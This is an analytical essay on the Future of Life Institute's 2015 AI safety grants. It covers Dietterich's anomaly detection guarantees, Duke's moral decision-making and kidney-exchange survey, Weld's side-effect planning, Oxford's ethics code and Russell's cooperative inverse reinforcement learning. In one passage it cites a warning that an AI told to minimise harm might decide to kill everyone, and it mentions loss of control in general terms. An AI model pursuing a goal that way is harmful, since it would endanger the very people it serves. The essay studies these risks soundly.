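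The group tried rejecting photographs when the program had low confidence in its answer. With the confidence threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the program wrongly rejected more than 20% of the insects it was trained to recognize and wrongly accepted more than 20% of other objects.

### Conformal prediction and anomaly detection

Dietterich's proposal combined two existing techniques. One of them, conformal prediction, lets a program answer with a list of possible labels instead of a single one. An invented example with three insect groups shows how it works:

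1. The researchers set aside 99 labelled photographs that they did not use in training. They give each a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program assigns to the correct label.
2. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new photograph, the program lists every label with a strangeness of 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

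If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are ranked together. The correct label is therefore on the list at least 95% of the time. If the program assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to the three groups, it lists the first two.

A leaf has no correct label, so the ideal answer is an empty list. But the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one is 33% or more and the list is never empty. Other scoring rules allow an empty list, but the group found that they could also fail. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) summarises the group's first-year tests. Conformal prediction worked very well on familiar categories. On unfamiliar ones, a standard method called a random forest became more confident in its wrong answers as the training data grew, which the summary calls "terrible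 results". A deep network trained on everyday photographs had a similar problem with pictures from the computer game NetHack.

The other technique, anomaly detection, measures how unusual an input is without choosing a label for it. The group's preferred detector, Isolation Forest, splits the training examples with random tests, such as whether an insect is longer than 8 millimetres, until each example is alone. An unusual example is usually alone after a few tests. The detector repeats this process many times and gives the highest scores to the examples that take the fewest tests to isolate on average.

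Dietterich planned to build these scores into conformal prediction. In an experiment he described in his address, a detector trained on the letters A and B did better than ordinary conformal prediction at spotting the rest of the alphabet. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

### How much data a detector needs

*Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues including Dietterich, works out how many examples a simple detector needs. It defines an anomaly as an input with a rare pattern, a combination of features that occurs much less often in the data than it would by chance. For example, if three yes-or-no features were each a coin toss, any given combination of them would occur in one case in eight. If a combination occurs in one in 800, its frequency is 0.01 times the chance rate.

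The user sets a threshold τ. The detector must flag every input with a pattern at or below τ and accept every input whose patterns are all above τ + ε. It may give either answer in between. Siddiqui and colleagues proved that the detector meets this standard with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples N satisfies

N ≥ (2 / (ε²U²)) × ln(2H / δ)

Here H is the number of possible patterns, and U is the lowest chance rate of any pattern. H appears inside a logarithm, so the number of examples needed grows slowly as features are added. With patterns of up to three features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 175,000 examples for 50 features and about 263,000 for 500. Longer patterns require many more examples because U is squared. Allowing six features in a pattern instead of three multiplies the requirement by more than 64.

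In practice the detectors needed far less data. On three test problems with 9 to 50 features, they nearly reached their best performance with about 1,000 examples. In at least two cases they got worse with more data. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what is statistically rare and what people count as an anomaly. The same mismatch limits how far the theorem can guarantee safety, because an input can be dangerous without having a rare pattern, or have one and be harmless.

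### A guarantee for unfamiliar categories

A detector's scores are of little use until someone sets a threshold for raising the alarm. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose this threshold without labelled examples of the unfamiliar categories, which it calls aliens. (Si Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who worked with Ziebart.) The method requires a clean set of familiar examples, an unlabelled sample that also contains aliens, and an estimate of the aliens' share of that sample.

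Suppose that a sample from a stream contains 1,000 specimens and biologists know that 10% are aliens. In the clean set, 80% of the familiar insects score below some threshold, so about 720 of the 900 familiar insects in the sample should do so too. If 725 specimens score below it, the other five must be aliens. The threshold therefore catches 95 of the 100 aliens, at the cost of 180 false alarms. In general,

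share of aliens missed = (M − (1 − α)C) / α

where α is the share of aliens, and M and C are the proportions of the mixed sample and the clean set that score below the threshold. Here it is (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1 = 0.05.

The calculation is sensitive to chance. If 730 specimens had scored below the threshold instead of 725, the estimated share of missed aliens would have doubled to 10%. Because of this sensitivity, the theorem requires about 315,000 examples in each set to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a threshold aimed at catching 95% of aliens catches at least 90% when 10% of the sample is alien. When only 1% is alien, it requires about 35 million. Liu and colleagues found that much smaller sets often worked. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

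The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, though a poor detector raises more false alarms. It also holds for any reasonable detector if the user overestimates the share of aliens, but in the tests, an overestimate of no more than one percentage point added between 1 and 34 points to the rate of false alarms. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) later worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of data between the two sets. They also tested nine ways to estimate the share of aliens when nobody knows an upper limit for it.

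The theorem assumes that future aliens will come from the same source as those already in the sample. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an adversary who chooses inputs to fool the system. The assumption also excludes objects unlike anything in the sample, the purest kind of unknown unknown. The method is better suited to a stream survey, where the same unlisted species turn up every year, than to a car encountering something for the first time.

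### Earlier research and other funders

Dietterich's group was studying anomaly detection before FLI existed. In a set of workshop slides, Dietterich dates the group's comparison of published detectors to 2013. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which three of them and another co-author developed ways to explain why a detector has flagged something. The FLI project's title included both "anomaly detection" and "explanation".

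Much of the first year's work continued this research. The group refined Isolation Forest and rebuilt the test problems from its earlier comparison, partly because reviewers had criticised a draft journal article. It also tested conformal prediction on unfamiliar categories, which was closer to the new part of the proposal.

Like Platzer, Dietterich also had support from the conventional funders that FLI meant to complement. Siddiqui and colleagues thank FLI and DARPA and list two contract numbers. Such numbers normally include the fiscal year, and these contain "11" and "15", so DARPA had probably supported related work since 2011. The 2018 paper credits FLI, a gift from the Chinese company Huawei and an NSF grant whose number indicates an award in fiscal year 2015. On his home page, Dietterich names the same four funders for his anomaly detection research and lists detecting failed sensors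 and attacks on computers among its uses.

### What Dietterich told his colleagues

On 26 January 2015, four days after FLI released its call, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes new directions in computing research. Horvitz, of Microsoft, was a former president of AAAI.

In March, while FLI was considering his application, Dietterich welcomed Musk's donation but played down the fear that had prompted it. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reports his view that mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic risks than machines running amok. An applicant who only wanted money would have had little reason to say so in public.

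Dietterich and Horvitz explained their position more fully that October in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. They thought the idea of an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, though they allowed that self-improvement might still produce large jumps in ability. They wanted researchers to study a possible loss of control even if it seemed very unlikely and distant.

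They urged colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks, which they considered more important: programming errors, cyberattacks, commands that a machine takes too literally, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and economic disruption. The first category covered how a system behaves in unforeseen situations, and they suggested a second process to monitor the system and raise an alert. In a video accompanying the article, Dietterich called robustness to unknown unknowns "the big challenge".

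Dietterich made this challenge the subject of his presidential address to AAAI in February 2016. He argued that AI had entered a new period in which researchers must build systems that cope with things their models omit. A larger model could not solve the problem completely, because nobody can list everything that might stop a car from starting, such as a potato in the tailpipe. A more complex model also needs more training data.

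Dietterich listed five things that AI should be robust to: mistakes by its operators, badly stated goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model and gaps in its model. He then described eight approaches to the last two, most of them developed by other researchers. One was to choose the actions with the best average over the worst 10% of outcomes, instead of over all outcomes. In his example, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up some of the best results. Researchers had proved that this approach also protects a system against certain errors in its model.

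The printed address deals with cars, surgery, finance, power grids and weapons, and does not discuss superintelligence. Dietterich opposed using autonomous weapons until someone could guarantee that the weapons and their human operators were robust as a combined system, and he thought a treaty banning such weapons would be safer.

In an interview on the page Kumar compiled, Dietterich said that the big risk in AI was the same as in any software, "that we build the wrong system". The interview mentions a 2018 conference, so it must be later than the rest. He did not think the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* had gone rogue, because it was doing what people had programmed it to do. He took the problem of badly stated goals seriously, but treated it as a matter of engineering. He also said that his group could guarantee, with high probability, to find 99% of new objects. With 10% aliens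 and 95% confidence, the theorem would require at least 7.9 million examples in each set to guarantee this.

Dietterich later expanded his idea of safety to include the people around the machine. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) began with organisations that run dangerous technology reliably because their staff are preoccupied with failure. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reviewed progress since his presidential address and added the detection of near misses. The outlines of these two talks do not show whether he still considered loss of control a very small and distant risk.

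### New justification or new agenda?

The grant looks partly like a new justification for an existing programme. The detectors, the test problems and the work on explanations all came before the grant, and the group could describe the same research to other audiences without mentioning AI safety. In an undated talk, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich applied the research to fraud and faulty equipment. The rare-pattern paper would probably have appeared without FLI, so by the definition used here it was most likely relabeling.

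The research on unfamiliar categories does better on the problem-choice test. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies rarely reported what share of items from such categories a method caught, which may be the figure that matters most for safety. Their standard of success was a guaranteed minimum for that share. But Dietterich had encountered the problem when he tried to use his insect classifier, and the NSF and Huawei also funded the work, so FLI's part in the change is uncertain.

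Dietterich also used his position to ask colleagues for more work on robustness, well beyond what his own group did. But the grant cannot have been his original reason, because he and Horvitz were writing about AI risk in January 2015, before FLI had awarded any money. The theme was not new to AAAI either, since Horvitz had given his presidential address on AI in the "open world" in 2008. Some approaches Dietterich recommended were already routine, including regularisation, which keeps models simple and is used in nearly all machine learning. His address therefore changed the emphasis of existing work more than it set a new agenda.

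Some evidence suggests that the project passes the use test. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, co-authored both papers on unfamiliar categories, and in 2021 he was the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. But the project also drew on his earlier work, since Liu and colleagues took the anomaly scores for their deep network experiment from a method he had published with another researcher.

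## Ethics projects at Duke, Washington and Oxford

Dietterich wanted AI systems to notice when they have misunderstood their surroundings, but a system that understands its surroundings can still do something most people would consider wrong. Three of FLI's grantees worked on versions of this problem. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University wanted AI systems to make moral judgements roughly as people do. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted planning programs to avoid harmful side effects, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford proposed to start developing a code of ethics for AI researchers.

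Few people would mistake these projects for relabeled machine learning. A critic could object, though, that they were ordinary academic ethics and had little to do with the dangers that prompted Musk's donation.

### Duke's plan for moral AI

FLI recommended $200,000 for Conitzer's project, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. His main partners at Duke were the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg, who studies moral psychology. They began by observing that most AI systems choose between actions by comparing only their consequences.

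The Duke team proposed to build moral considerations into AI, including rights, roles, the difference between killing people and failing to save them, promises, motives and intentions. People may cite any of the first three to explain why a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this would be wrong, even though counting lives favours it.

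*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) described two ways for AI to make moral decisions. One extends game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. The other trains a program on human moral judgements.

### Betrayal in the trust game

They explained the first approach with the trust game, a standard experiment for two players:

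1. Player 1 receives $100 and may hand back any part of it.
2. The experimenter triples whatever she hands back and gives it to player 2.
3. Player 2 may return any part of this money to player 1.

If player 1 hands back $50, player 2 receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends with $125 and he keeps $75. But if both players care only about their own money, player 2 has no reason to return anything. Player 1 can foresee this, so she keeps her $100 and he gets nothing. In experiments, people usually do hand over money and return some of it.

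Game theorists can easily model a player 2 who is simply generous by assuming that he values player 1's money as well as his own. Conitzer and colleagues thought this left out an important fact, that player 2 owes player 1 something because she trusted him. His obligation depends on what she did earlier and not only on how much each of them ends up with.

Their solution came from a 2008 paper by Conitzer, Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain. The method solves the game for selfish players, changes their preferences based on the result, and then solves it again. In the selfish solution, player 1 ends with $100 and player 2 with nothing. The method then makes player 2 want player 1 to end with at least $100, as long as he does no worse than before. If she hands over $50, he will return at least $50 of his $150, so she loses nothing and he can gain up to $100.

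The 2008 method works only for two players who can both see everything that has happened in the game. Some moral distinctions also disappear when a researcher draws a situation as a game. For example, a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it to another track, where it will kill someone else. The two choices look identical in the usual diagram, since each leads to one death, but many people think that diverting the train is worse. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one choice at each decision as the "passive" one, so that a program could distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

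### Learning from people's judgements

In the second approach, researchers describe each moral problem as a list of features, such as how many people an action would probably kill and who was at fault. They ask people which actions are wrong and train a program to predict the answers. Conitzer and colleagues wanted features that apply in many settings and looked to moral psychology for candidates such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They also wanted programs whose reasoning people could follow, because we often expect others to explain their moral decisions.

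Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes the team's early results. The researchers used recommender systems, the kind of software that predicts which films a customer will like, to predict how people would rate the wrongness of various acts on a scale from 1 to 5. The best program was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always guessing the most common rating would probably be right more than 20% of the time.

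The team also asked people when they would let a computer make a morally important decision, such as assigning donated kidneys or guiding a military drone. The answers depended mainly on whether people thought computers could do complicated tasks, and less on concerns about fairness or harm. Most participants preferred the computer for more familiar tasks, such as calculating insurance premiums.

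One objection to this approach is that a program trained on human judgements can never be morally better than people. Conitzer and colleagues replied that combining many people's views can remove individual mistakes. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 90% of the time.

The reply fails when people share the same mistake. Conitzer recognised this problem in an interview that Kumar reproduces, saying that the same tests a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a hundred years from now may be appalled by how we treat animals. A program that learned today's morality could therefore help preserve its faults.

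### Who should get the kidney?

The team's most complete demonstration was a study of kidney exchanges. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. Two such patients may be able to swap donors, and longer cycles are also possible. Surgeons have to carry out all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because a donor might otherwise back out once their own partner had received a kidney. Finding the best set of swaps among many pairs is too complex to do by hand, so exchanges in several countries use algorithms.

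In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked which patients the algorithm should prioritize when either choice would allow the same number of transplants. They list Conitzer's FLI project among their funders, and they ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, during the grant round.

The team first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally should and should not consider. Participants gave 80 answers in favour of considering age and 10 against. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, received 53 for and 5 against, and general health received 44 for and 9 against. The next most popular, whether the patient had dependants, received only 18 for, so the team kept the first three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased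 its total.

The team then described eight imaginary patients, one for each combination of two ages, two levels of drinking before diagnosis and two states of health. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each should receive a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices.

| Age | Alcohol | Other illness | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
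| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

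People held heavy drinking against a patient more than cancer in remission. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank did better overall than a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer in remission, so people did not always favour the young.

The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers i is

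P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

For the first two patients in the table, this gives 1/1.236, or about 81%.

Freedman and colleagues also estimated how much each disadvantage lowers a patient's score. Their printed results seem to have neighbouring rows swapped, because the figures are inconsistent with one another. When the rows are swapped back, cancer multiplies the score by about 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09, and the eight patients rank in the same order as in the table.

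### From scores to transplants

The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much a life is worth. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Nobody in the survey had said whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so the team used the scores only to break ties. Its algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

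For example, suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, so one of the two must go without a kidney. An ordinary algorithm picks between them arbitrarily, whereas the new one picks the patient with the higher score. It would never choose a two-way swap over a three-way swap, whoever the patients were.

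The team compared the two algorithms in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both matched about 61.7% of the pairs who joined, so the moral priorities changed who was matched without noticeably reducing the total. The ordinary algorithm matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, but the new one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured.

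Almost all of this difference was among pairs who are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm. The results hardly changed when the team replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. This makes sense, because only the order matters when a tie is between two individual patients.

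Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in real hospitals. The people they surveyed may not have been typical of the public, and they had no expert advice on questions such as how dangerous a cancer in remission is. A real exchange would also need to consult patients, donors and surgeons, and allow for more than two ages.

### What Duke's grant changed

The Duke project drew on earlier work. Conitzer had developed the game theory method by 2008, and the first predictions used data that members of the group had already collected. John Dickerson, who co-wrote the kidney study, had published research in 2015 on combining human values with machine learning in kidney exchanges. The project's new contribution was to ask the public which facts should count and to trace the effects of their answers on patients.

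The project does well on the problem-choice test if "safety" includes ethics, as it did in FLI's call. The kidney study's experiment depended on its ethical question, whereas Ermon's work would have been the same without the references to self-driving cars. The long-term aim had less effect on the research. Conitzer's proposal referred to "highly advanced" AI systems that would act ethically, but the finished study dealt with eight kinds of patient and an algorithm that did exactly what its designers intended.

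It is less clear whether Duke needed FLI's money. The 2017 paper also acknowledges funding from the NSF and the US Army's research office, and the kidney study lists the NSF, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and a Duke programme. One NSF award appears in both papers, and its number suggests it dates from the 2015 fiscal year. So other funders were willing to pay for at least part of the research. The project was probably not relabeling, because the team did more than continue an earlier programme, but it might well have gone ahead in some form without FLI.

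There is a little evidence that others used the results. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) thanks the Duke team for its survey data and uses a type of model that economists developed to study car prices. It also thanks Dickerson for an earlier version of its simulation, so it does not show that researchers unconnected to the project adopted the method.

Freedman and colleagues described their purpose more modestly than the 2015 proposal had. They gave three reasons to let computers make moral decisions: some decisions are too fast for people, some are too numerous and individually too small, and some are part of a calculation that people cannot do. They thought their method was best suited to narrow fields where people can say which features matter.

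In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer later made the doubt about automation his main subject. He points out that logic, probability and strategic decisions all have well-defined mathematical frameworks, but moral reasoning has no widely accepted one. He considers this a reason to question how far people can rely on AI in moral matters. In 2017 he and his colleagues had hoped to move towards such a general framework.

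### Weld and the First Law of Robotics

Weld's project concerned planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* explains that such programs don't understand harm and cannot tell good side effects from bad ones. Weld wanted people to be able to give a program a set of social norms and trust that it would not knowingly break them. This required better planning methods and a way to connect words such as "harm" to things the program could detect. FLI recommended $200,000 for the project.

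Weld had already raised the problem in 1994, when he and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure a human being. They asked how to define harm precisely enough for a program, and how a program could avoid it without an impossibly long calculation. One of their examples was a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting files that nobody has backed up. They proposed two kinds of instruction. "Dont-disturb" forbids the program to change a given condition at any point, while "restore" allows a temporary change as long as the program undoes it by the end.

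Such instructions are easiest to follow when the program knows exactly what each action will do. The 2015 proposal was about planning under uncertainty, where an absolute ban may leave no permissible action. In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a 10-minute route with a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking someone over, or a 12-minute route with a 1 in 100,000 chance. A rule against any risk would forbid both routes, so the robot would stay where it was.

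The designers could instead treat an accident as equivalent to a long delay. If they set the penalty at 1,000 minutes, the expected costs are

10 + 1,000/1,000 = 11 minutes for the fast route

12 + 1,000/100,000 = 12.01 minutes for the safe route

and the robot chooses the fast route. With a penalty of 10,000 minutes, the costs are 20 and 12.1, and it chooses the safe one. Its conduct therefore depends on a number that the designers may have picked with little thought. Another option is to forbid any route with a risk above, say, 1 in 10,000. The robot would then take the safe route however much time the other would save, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

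Weld's earlier interest makes it hard to argue that he adopted safety to suit FLI's call. He and Etzioni had described their concern as a matter of safety when there was no special funding for it, and the proposal applied it to a setting where their original solution was not enough. He might have returned to the subject without a grant, but like the effective altruists in Open Philanthropy's tally, he would not have been relabeling other work as safety.

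The Future of Life Institute credits Weld with no papers in its report for 2016, as with Aiken. The report covers only the first part of the grant, so it doesn't show that the project failed. But with no papers listed, the case for the grant rests mainly on the quality of its research question.

The only item by Weld that the Future of Life Institute lists among the round's results is "The real threat of artificial intelligence", a May 2016 commentary for the technology news site GeekWire. The headline is poor evidence of Weld's views on superintelligence, especially since editors often write headlines. It does imply that people were worrying about the wrong threat, and in 2016 the obvious candidate was superintelligent machines.

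Weld's decision to sign the Asilomar principles the following year suggests that he did not dismiss the long-term danger altogether, though he may have thought it small or distant. The principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. One of them calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI, in proportion to their expected impact. Weld discusses the conference and his decision to sign in FLI's *Dan Weld Interview*.

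### Oxford's code of ethics

Wooldridge's project, *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research*, was cheaper, at $125,000 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge*). Wooldridge, then head of Oxford's computer science department, worked with two philosophers, Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. They wanted to learn from medicine, where researchers expect to consider ethical questions when they plan a study, and apply the lessons to medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. They also planned to ask whether a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence.

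The main result was Boddington's book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in 2017 with forewords by Wooldridge and Millican. According to the University of Oxford, she wrote it while working on the project, with funding from FLI. She also wrote a paper on what makes AI ethics distinctive and a commentary on a British research council's principles for robotics. In June 2016 the team held a one-day workshop for people working on AI and ethics, and invited members of Oxford and Cambridge research centres that study extreme risks.

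The project had promised only to start developing a code, and it did not produce a finished one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Boddington still hoped that the discussion would eventually lead to a code. Her research had given her reasons for caution. The University of Oxford's *Towards a code of ethics in AI* (2017) lists how AI undermines the basis of traditional professional codes as one of her themes.

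Boddington's central concern was agency, meaning who or what is acting. A medical code sets out how doctors should treat patients, and it works because doctors make the decisions and can answer for them. If a machine makes part of a decision, the code may apply to someone who no longer controls the result. She thought existing approaches to ethics often covered this problem too little.

The team also had practical questions about codes, including whom a code is for, who should write it, who would enforce it, and whether having one could do harm. The University of Oxford's page *Developing codes of ethics for AI*, where these questions appear, warns that hype about AI can draw attention to real concerns but also distract from them.

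These are sensible questions, but most would apply to a code for any powerful technology. The exception is agency, which also has the clearest connection to advanced AI, because the more a machine decides for itself, the less of its behavior a code for its makers can govern. The project is therefore borderline on the problem-choice test. It does better on the funding test, because the university credits only FLI as a funder and the money supported a book that a computer science department would not normally pay for. A humanities funder might have supported it, but there is no sign that one offered to.

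### Can a sceptic do the research FLI wanted?

In the interview reproduced by Kumar, Conitzer said that a rogue AI bent on wiping out humanity was not a realistic threat and would not be for a very long time. His team was concerned with the hard moral choices that people already face every day. But he thought that human-like AI might be only decades away, and that it made sense to "think about these things a little bit ahead".

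There is a good argument that such doubts should not matter. FLI's call set conditions for the research but not for applicants' beliefs. One of its example questions was how a self-driving vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. Conitzer and Weld could both help answer that whatever they thought about superintelligence. A reader can also check a proof or a survey without knowing its author's opinions. If FLI had funded only people who already feared advanced AI, it would have had little chance of interesting the rest of the field.

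The opposite argument is that a researcher's beliefs affect which problems they choose and when they consider one solved. A researcher who cares about kidney patients can reasonably stop once an algorithm reflects the public's priorities, but one who fears a highly capable AI would have to continue, because such a system could find options that no survey had covered, and people might be unable to correct its mistakes.

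Freedman and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They warned that a computer told to minimise harm might decide to kill everyone, and that a program trained on moral examples might learn superficial patterns that fail in new situations. They therefore limited their method to fields where people already know which features matter. That is a sound choice for a kidney exchange, but it leaves out the situations that people worry about most with advanced AI.

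The first argument is stronger on whether a sceptic was eligible, and the second on whether the work deserved priority. Near-term work had to be a likely first step towards long-term solutions to earn priority. Weld's question meets that condition most easily, because a program that ignores side effects becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whatever its designer believes about the future. Duke's survey method meets the condition only if researchers can extend the method to choices that nobody has thought to ask about.

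## Value alignment: Stuart Russell and the researchers already working on AI risk

Conitzer and Weld could do what FLI asked whether or not they worried about superintelligent machines, but other grantees had been working on that risk for years. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had helped write FLI's research priorities. Owain Evans worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Paul Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. MIRI and AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, existed only to study advanced AI. Most of these grantees' FLI projects concerned value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's objectives match what people want.

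The highlights in the Future of Life Institute's July 2015 announcement begin with three projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, followed by MIRI's project. It is implausible to call these projects relabeled machine learning, but the grantees might have done the same research without FLI's money.

### A robot that does not know what people want

Russell received about $340,000. He proposed to build AI systems that learn people's values by watching them, as people do with one another, and he saw two difficulties. People have limited abilities, so a machine should not take our failure to cure cancer as evidence that we don't care about it. The machine also has limited time, so it has to balance thinking further about what people want against the need to act.

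The core of the plan was an extension of inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring rewards from behaviour. If a man makes coffee every morning, the program infers that he values coffee.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, with Russell as last author, pointed out two flaws in using this method for value alignment. First, a robot that adopted the man's rewards as its own would want to drink coffee. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the man's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the man acts as efficiently as he can, as if the robot were not there. But someone who makes coffee quickly is a poor teacher. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise,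 even if the first cups were bad.

They therefore described value alignment as a game for two players, a person and a robot:

1. Chance selects the person's preferences, which the letter θ represents. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. On each turn, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot. Each sees what the other did.
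3. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the person's preferences.

The robot scores points only by giving the person what she wants. This gives it a reason to find out what that is and gives her a reason to teach it, without anyone having to program either motive separately.

### When one of each is better than two staples

To show the value of teaching, the paper describes a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

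Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, which would be worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining possibilities is 0.25, so the robot acts as though staples were worth three times as much as paperclips, and makes 90 staples. Her total is

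1.02 + 90 × 0.51 = 46.92

If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each. Her total is then

1 + 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 51

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same arithmetic, making one of each is better for her whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knows she will do this still does best to make 50 of each when it sees one of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

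Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting optimally in isolation is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects people to act that way. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption, which underlies inverse reinforcement learning.

They also tried the idea on a simulated robot that learned where to go on a grid. A demonstrator that maximised its reward went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that chose its path to be informative visited both good areas. The informative demonstrations did better on all three of the researchers' measures over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot used a learning algorithm that Ziebart, another FLI grantee, had published with colleagues in 2008. No people took part, so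 the experiment shows that teaching would help, but it doesn't show that real users would teach well.

The theory also assumes that the person knows her own preferences exactly. Someone who is confused about what she wants, or who makes the same mistake every day, could teach the robot the wrong thing. The best joint strategy further assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a plan in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

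### Old tools, a new question and a planning paper

Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had used it in 2004 to train machines by demonstration. Russell had worked on the other main part of the proposal, metareasoning, since around 1990. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason, as when a chess player with five minutes left decides whether to spend one of them on this move. It also helps with value alignment, because a machine that accounts for how far ahead a person can think won't interpret her bad move as a wish to lose.

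So the project used methods similar to those in Russell's earlier work but addressed a substantially different question. Inverse reinforcement learning had mostly served to explain or copy behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what arrangement would leave the person best off, and by that standard they found fault with a method Russell had introduced. The paper's theorems would hold without its safety argument, and they are also useful to anyone who trains household robots. But the paper does well on the problem-choice test, because the requirement that the robot always serve the person's reward, and never its own, came from the alignment problem.

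The same grant apparently also supported quite different work. The Future of Life Institute's list of publications from the round includes a 2016 paper by Aijun Bai and Russell on state and action abstractions in Monte Carlo tree search. In this planning method, a program simulates many possible futures at random and spends most of its time on the ones that look promising. Abstraction makes the search smaller by treating similar situations as one. For instance, a delivery robot might ignore the colour of the cars it passes.

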